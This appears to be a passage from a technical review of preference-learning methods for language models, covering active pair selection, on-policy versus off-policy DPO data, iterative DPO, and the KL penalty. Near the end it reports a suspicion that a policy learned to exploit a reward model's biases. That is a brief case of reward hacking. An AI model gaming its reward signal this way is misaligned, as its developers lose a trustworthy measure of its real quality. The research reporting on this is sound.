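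Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama 3.1 8B with prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and a reward model as the judge. In the first round, the policy and the reference model are the same, so PILAF is identical to ordinary sampling. The researchers therefore started every method from the same first-round model and compared the methods in the second round.

| How the software drew each pair | Average reward | KL divergence | J |
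|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
| Highest and lowest of eight by implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| Current policy and reference model, with a modified loss | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |

PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards around halfway through training. Feng and colleagues reported savings in annotation and computing of over 40% in their summary and around 40% in their detailed results. Sampling a pair takes 1.5 times as much computation on average, because π⁺ and π⁻ require running both models. With 40% fewer pairs, generating responses would take about 90% of the original computation, so most of the benefit would come from needing fewer labels.

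When Feng and colleagues updated the policy after every batch of labels, PILAF reached only a slightly higher final reward than ordinary sampling (−4.88 against −4.96). But its policy stayed closer to the reference model, with a KL divergence of 15.4 instead of 21.5. They leave tests with human annotators to future work.

### Evidence from human labels

Some researchers test selection algorithms on comparisons that people have already labelled. They hide the labels, let the algorithm choose which ones to reveal, and train a reward model on the revealed comparisons.

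Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, did this with Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. Their rule looks for pairs whose winner is still in doubt, the opposite of seeking large gaps. For each pair, it calculates

remaining uncertainty = D − |estimated reward gap|

D is the margin of error in the estimated gap. If one pair has an estimated gap of 3 with D = 2, and another has a gap of 0.2 with D = 0.6, Zhao and Jun's rule chooses the second pair, because its remaining uncertainty is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, compared with 2 − 3 = −1 for the first. A rule based only on the margin of error would choose the first pair, even though its winner is already clear.

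They show how much this can reduce the number of labels needed, using an example with d unrelated kinds of pair, where one kind has a small gap ε and the others have a gap of 1. Choosing by margin of error alone takes a number of labels roughly proportional to d/ε², because it keeps selecting pairs whose winner is already clear. Their rule takes roughly d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 kinds of pair and a gap of 0.1, their rule would need 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

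In the test on human labels, the rule chose 50 comparisons at a time, and the researchers trained a linear reward model on a language model's fixed representations of the responses. Averaged over 50 runs, this reward model predicted held-out human choices more accurately than those trained on comparisons chosen at random or by four other active methods. It was also better at choosing the best of eight new responses, as scored by two larger reward models, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

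Zhao and Jun aim to predict the winner of every pair, and such predictions are most likely to be wrong for close pairs. Melikidze and colleagues' strongest results came from training a policy directly, which requires examples with a clear difference in quality. The best pairs to compare may therefore depend on whether a developer is training a reward model or using DPO.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) reports less encouraging results for comparisons of Reddit summaries. Each active method chose the comparison that seemed most informative from 16 drawn at random, but none significantly outperformed random selection. One method chose the comparison whose winner the reward model predicted with the least confidence. The paper suggests that this failed because confidence can be low for two reasons. The model may have been trained on too few similar comparisons, which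 a new label helps to correct, or people may disagree about which summary is better, in which case the next label will be almost as unpredictable as the last. Zhao and Jun's margin of error shrinks as similar labels accumulate, so their rule eventually stops choosing pairs on which people disagree.

Tests on stored labels can't show what would happen if an algorithm chose from new responses while annotators worked. The retraining schedule would also be different. Melikidze and colleagues retrained their ensemble after every 64 prompts, about 950 times in total, while Meta collected its Llama 2 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. With batches that large, the algorithm would have to choose thousands of pairs using a single set of estimates, and many of those pairs might resolve the same uncertainty.

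## On-policy and off-policy pairs in direct preference optimisation

Unlike reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from responses it generates, DPO trains the policy only on the responses in the preference pairs and generates none during an update. It therefore matters whether the policy would have been likely to generate those responses itself.

Most experiments on this question count a response as on-policy if it came from the model as it was just before DPO. Reward models, not people, labelled the pairs in every experiment whose win rates are given below.

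### One update with each kind of pair

For a prompt x, a chosen response a and a rejected response b, the DPO loss is

−log σ(β log[π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)] − β log[π(b | x) / π_ref(b | x)])

Write g for the gap between the two implicit rewards, which is the whole expression inside σ. One step of training moves the policy's parameters in the direction

β σ(−g) [∇ log π(a | x) − ∇ log π(b | x)]

The part in brackets raises the probability of a and lowers that of b, and β σ(−g) sets the size of the step. Before the first update, the policy is identical to the reference model, so g is zero and σ(−g) is 0.5 for every pair, whichever model wrote the responses. As the policy starts to favour a, g grows and the steps shrink.

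Suppose a policy explains why the sky is blue in one of four ways, each with its own logit. The table shows the effect of one update that raises the chosen explanation's logit by 0.5 and lowers the rejected one's by 0.5.

| Explanation | Before | After preferring "mix of colours" to "Rayleigh scattering" | After preferring "waves on a pond" to "blue paint" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of colours | 60% | 80.3% | 60.0% |
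| Rayleigh scattering | 39.8% | 19.6% | 39.8% |
| Waves on a pond | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.16% |
| Blue paint | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.06% |

The on-policy pair changes about one response in five, while the off-policy pair, which another model wrote, changes fewer than one in a thousand. But with β at 0.1, about 22 updates on the off-policy pair would make the policy use the pond comparison half the time. A stronger model's response can therefore teach the policy to write something it almost never wrote before.

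DPO can still learn a chosen response to which the reference model gives a probability near zero. *P²-DPO* (2026), which applies DPO to models that describe images, argues that it can't, because dividing by that probability makes the implicit reward enormous, so σ(−g) falls to zero and the update vanishes. But the policy starts with the same tiny probability, so the ratio starts at 1. In the example, σ(−g) is still 0.2 when the pond comparison reaches half of all responses. If the comparison's probability had started at one in a million, σ(−g) would be 0.06 by then. Learning slows down mainly because the policy has already learned the response.

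Real language models adjust shared parameters rather than a separate logit for each response, so an update on one text also changes the probability of others. Unexpected tokens produce the strongest updates, because the slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, which is 0.05 for a token with a probability of 95% and 0.99 for one with a probability of 1%. Off-policy text can therefore change a model considerably, though the change may be in style rather than quality.

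### What the policy can learn from its own responses

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that DPO cannot directly make a good response more likely if that response never appears in the pairs. They prove a version of this claim in which the missing response's probability does not change. When responses share model parameters, its probability can rise or fall, but nothing in the data pushes it up.

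This limits training on the policy's own responses. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes such training as reshaping what the policy already does more than adding to it. Repeated rounds reduce this limit. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), if each batch is large enough, each update improves the policy's coverage of the best responses, which makes the next update more accurate. But this can only begin if the first batch contains some good responses.

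Developers can also pair a stronger model's response with one from the current policy. Pan and colleagues show that when the stronger model's response is always the chosen one, DPO is almost the same as fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. At the start of training, DPO pushes down the probability of every rejected response equally strongly. Because the policy's probabilities must add up to one, pushing down a random sample of its own responses has no effect on average. This leaves only the upward push on the stronger model's responses and a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

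Their experiment was consistent with this. With Tulu 3 8B SFT as the starting model and prompts from UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. In AlpacaEval 2, an AI judge compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. The win rates in this section are length-controlled, meaning they correct for the judge's preference for long responses.

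### Early comparisons and iterative DPO

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), by Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, made the case for on-policy data. It found that methods that sample from the policy during training clearly beat methods that use a fixed dataset. The researchers concluded that neither the fixed data's quality nor its coverage of possible responses could explain the gap on its own. Policies trained on fixed data became better at telling which response in a pair was preferred, but worse at writing responses.

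*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar et al., 2024) compares several training methods on small illustrative problems and on full-sized language models. It groups on-policy sampling with methods that lower the probability of rejected responses because both are "mode-seeking", meaning that they concentrate probability on some of the best responses instead of spreading it over everything in the data.

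In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) have reservations about both papers. They consider Tajwar and colleagues' controlled setting too different from ordinary assistant training, and they note that Tang and colleagues found the smallest gap on the most general task, which used prompts from a public chatbot comparison site. Other studies compared PPO on the policy's own responses with DPO on a fixed dataset, so they varied both the algorithm and the data.

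Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, published a full recipe for DPO in repeated rounds. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on instructions and then ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. In each round, they:

1. sampled several responses per prompt from the latest policy, half at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7;
2. scored the responses with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst;
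3. trained the policy with DPO on the pairs from all rounds so far.

Each round continued from the previous round's policy, which halved the training time, but the original fine-tuned model remained the reference. The win rate rose from 10.2% before DPO to 31.3%, compared with 22.5% for ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. Fresh sampling may account for only part of the nine-point difference, which reflects the whole recipe, including the choice of the best and worst responses.

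Dong and colleagues also warn against relying on the benchmark. They could raise the win rate to 44.8%, but scores on academic tests then fell significantly. They released the model with the lower win rate after people checked its answers to randomly chosen prompts.

### Conflicting results

Later experiments used the same DPO loss and changed only the pairs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from the policy and five from a larger model. They scored the responses with a reward model and paired the best and worst from each source.

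The least trained policy, a version of Mistral 7B with only basic fine-tuning, did significantly better when trained on pairs from Qwen2.5-72B than on its own. Two policies that had already been trained extensively did slightly worse on the larger model's pairs than on their own.

| Policy | Larger model | Before DPO | Policy's own pairs | Larger model's pairs | Larger model starts, policy finishes |
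|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B | 22.6% | 48.1% | 46.9% | 50.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.9% | 68.4% | 65.8% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B | 47.9% | 68.4% | 65.9% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Athene-70B | 47.9% | 68.4% | 57.2% | 70.1% |

In the method that gives the paper its name, shown in the last column, the larger model writes the first two to eight tokens and the policy completes the response. In one example, the policy on its own declined to describe a personal event, but told a detailed story when given the opening "A few years ago". For Gemma, responses with these openings had most of the larger model's advantage in reward and were almost as typical of the policy as its own responses. Wang and colleagues searched for the best training settings and opening length for their method, but used another paper's recommended settings for the on-policy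 baseline, which may exaggerate the gain.

Li and Khashabi compared the policy's own responses, the existing responses in two public datasets, and an equal mixture of the two kinds. Every version had the same number of pairs.

| Policy | Dataset | Dataset's responses | Policy's own responses | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | UltraFeedback | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | HelpSteer2 | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
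| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |

The two sources were nearly equal, and the mixture beat both every time. This fits He and colleagues' finding that pairs with one response from the policy and one from another model worked best. Extra variety alone does not explain the mixture's advantage. When Li and Khashabi made Llama's own responses more varied by raising the temperature from 1 to 3, the win rate fell slightly, from 26.9% to 26.2%, because the responses got worse.

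In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds, using either UltraFeedback's responses or the model's own in each round.

| Responses used | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (fine-tuned only) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| UltraFeedback, then UltraFeedback | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
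| UltraFeedback, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then UltraFeedback | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama 3 always gained more from its own responses than from UltraFeedback's. Phi-2 always did better with UltraFeedback's, though by margins small enough to be noise. Zephyr did better with UltraFeedback's at first and then gained far more from its own.

### The stage of training

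Sun and colleagues explain this pattern by dividing training into two stages. At first, a policy has learned little about what the judge prefers and rarely writes good responses, so it benefits most from varied examples. Once it can write good responses, it benefits more from high-quality ones.

In one test, Zephyr was trained on pairs written by Llama 3 8B Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In a first round of preference training, these pairs raised the win rate by only 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback's. After a first round on UltraFeedback, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback data. Zephyr wrote neither set, so both were off-policy, and a difference between on-policy and off-policy pairs can't explain the reversal. But pairs of Zephyr's own responses raised the win rate even more in the second round, by 12.5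 points.

Sun and colleagues propose a test for choosing a source. For each prompt, a judge compares two of the policy's responses with two from the other source, and the developer trains on whichever source wins more often. Llama 3's responses won 62% of these comparisons. Zephyr's won 40% before a round of training on UltraFeedback and 66% after it. The test identified the better source in eight of the nine comparisons in the table, and in all six with two other weak models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia 6.9B.

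The test seems less reliable when the other source is a much stronger model. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-72B's responses had higher average rewards than those of Llama 3 or Gemma 2, so they would presumably have won most comparisons. Yet both policies did slightly better when trained on their own pairs. The test measures only which responses are better, not how much they differ from what the policy would write.

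### The strength of the policy and of the other source

Llama 3 8B Instruct's own responses beat UltraFeedback's by 6.3 points in Sun and colleagues' first round, but beat Qwen2.5-72B's by only 1.2 in Wang and colleagues' experiment. These results differ less than they appear to, because UltraFeedback's pool includes many models weaker than Llama 3, while Qwen2.5-72B is much stronger. The two groups also used different reward models as judges, which may also have contributed to the gap.

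A weak starting policy does not always do better with outside data, however. Tulu 3 8B SFT started with a win rate of 8.5%, close to Zephyr's 8.1%, but did about equally well when trained on its own responses and on UltraFeedback's. Outside data was most clearly better with Zephyr and with Wang and colleagues' Mistral policy. These two results support each other, but both models are lightly fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, so they provide little evidence about weak models in general.

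Pairs from a stronger model are not always better. Gemma did 8.6 points worse when trained on pairs from Athene-70B than on pairs from Qwen2.5-72B. Wang and colleagues cite this as a sign that off-policy training is unstable, but they don't identify the cause.

In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) had the opposite problem, because their outside source was weaker than the policy. They trained EuroLLM-9B in seven European languages, using pairs from its own responses or from aya-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. They conclude that the benefit depends on whether the policy wrote the responses, not on how good they are. When they trained on all the languages together, the average gain on language and knowledge tests was 0.4 points with EuroLLM's own responses and 0.2 with aya's. The difference is small, and aya-3B scored lower than EuroLLM in every language before training. They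 also sampled aya's responses at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM's at 0.7, so aya's pairs probably contained less variety.

### The quality of the chosen response

Pan and colleagues think the quality of the chosen response matters most, regardless of its source. Using UltraFeedback prompts, they sorted five responses to each prompt by reward. When they always rejected the worst response, improving the chosen one from "low" to "best" raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they always chose the best response and changed the rejected one, the win rate varied only between 33.6% and 36.5%.

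Improving the chosen response also widens the gap between it and the rejected response, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. A wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses stayed the same, while better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gaps were similar. This seems to conflict with the Delta Learning experiments, in which the gap mattered more and weak chosen responses worked well. But the narrowest gaps in Pan and colleagues' test may already have been wide enough, since the benefit of a wider gap also levelled off beyond a certain point in the Delta Learning experiments.

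On-policy data helped more when the chosen responses were good. Replacing 10% of the data with pairs whose rejected response came from the policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% with high-quality chosen responses, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with low-quality ones. Replacing 20% brought no further gain in either case.

In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger search. They trained 225 models with each of four methods, including DPO. On Magpie-Air, a dataset written by a stronger model than those being trained, most methods did best with the dataset's responses. On UltraFeedback, whose responses were worse than the policies' own, most did best with new samples from the starting policy.

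### The KL penalty

In Matrenok and colleagues' experiments, the best source of responses also depended on β, the strength of the KL penalty. They used their own method, QRPO, which replaces a response's reward with its rank among the reference model's responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Magpie-Air, a Llama policy did better with its own samples at β = 0.1. At β = 0.003, it did best with the stronger model's responses, and this combination gave the highest reward overall.

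The mathematics of QRPO suggests why. Its ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by

exp(rank/β) / [β(exp(1/β) − 1)]

The ideal policy can make a kind of answer at most about 1/β times as likely as the policy does, which is 10 times at β = 0.1 and 333 times at β = 0.003. If the policy gives that kind of answer 0.1% of the time, the ideal policy gives it at most about 1% of the time with the larger β and 33% with the smaller one. A strong penalty therefore leaves little room to adopt a stronger model's habits, however good they are. This bound doesn't apply to DPO, because it requires a fixed upper limit on rewards and DPO's rewards have none.

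Matrenok and colleagues caution that training on another model's responses with a very small β suits narrow benchmarks better than the large training runs behind commercial assistants. Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO at β = 0.1, over several rounds of new samples. Two careful experiments could therefore reach different conclusions about the best source of responses because they used different values of β.

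### The task

Li and Khashabi found that the best source of responses varied by task, even though the overall win rates were close. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, training on its own responses beat training on UltraFeedback's by 5.7 points on mathematics prompts and 7.0 on programming, but did worse by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. Answer length did not explain the difference.

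One possible reason is that a policy's attempts at a mathematics problem often include both right and wrong answers, so the judge has a clear difference to label. Its attempts at a story may all be similar, and adding stories from other models would give the judge more distinct options. But each category contains only part of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so the differences between categories are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found that training EuroLLM on its own responses improved programming and creative writing in nearly every language, and that mathematics was the weakest category. They suggest that this is because mathematics made up a small share of their training prompts.

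### Which results apply to reward models

None of these experiments compared the accuracy of a reward model trained on the policy's own responses with that of one trained on outside responses, so they can't show whether fresh comparisons keep a reward model accurate.

The argument about improbable text applies only to DPO. A reward model's loss doesn't include the probability of generating a response, so the model can learn just as easily from text the policy would never produce. Pan and colleagues' finding about chosen responses probably doesn't apply to reward models either, because a reward model imitates neither response and has to score bad responses low as reliably as it scores good ones high. The same pairs can work well for DPO and badly for a reward model. Melikidze and colleagues' fixed Qwen pairs, for example, were the best on average for DPO and the worst for a reward model.

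*The Importance of Online Data* (Song et al., 2024), a theoretical paper on coverage, argues that reinforcement learning can outperform DPO on a fixed dataset when the comparisons are not diverse enough, because reinforcement learning also samples from the policy. The paper proposes HyPO, which adds unlabelled samples from the policy to DPO to control the KL divergence. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* shows that reinforcement learning, ordinary DPO or DPO with new samples can each perform best, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is misspecified.

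Iterative DPO also depends on a reward model when no person labels the new pairs. Dong and colleagues trained theirs once, on public datasets, and used it to label responses from three successive policies, so it was subject to the distribution shift described earlier. Zhang and colleagues found that DPO with continuous sampling scored within 0.2 points of the starting model on Danish tasks, while DPO on pairs collected in advance gained about 0.6. They suspect the policy learned to exploit the reward model's biases, but they tested only one language and sampled 16 responses per prompt instead of 64.
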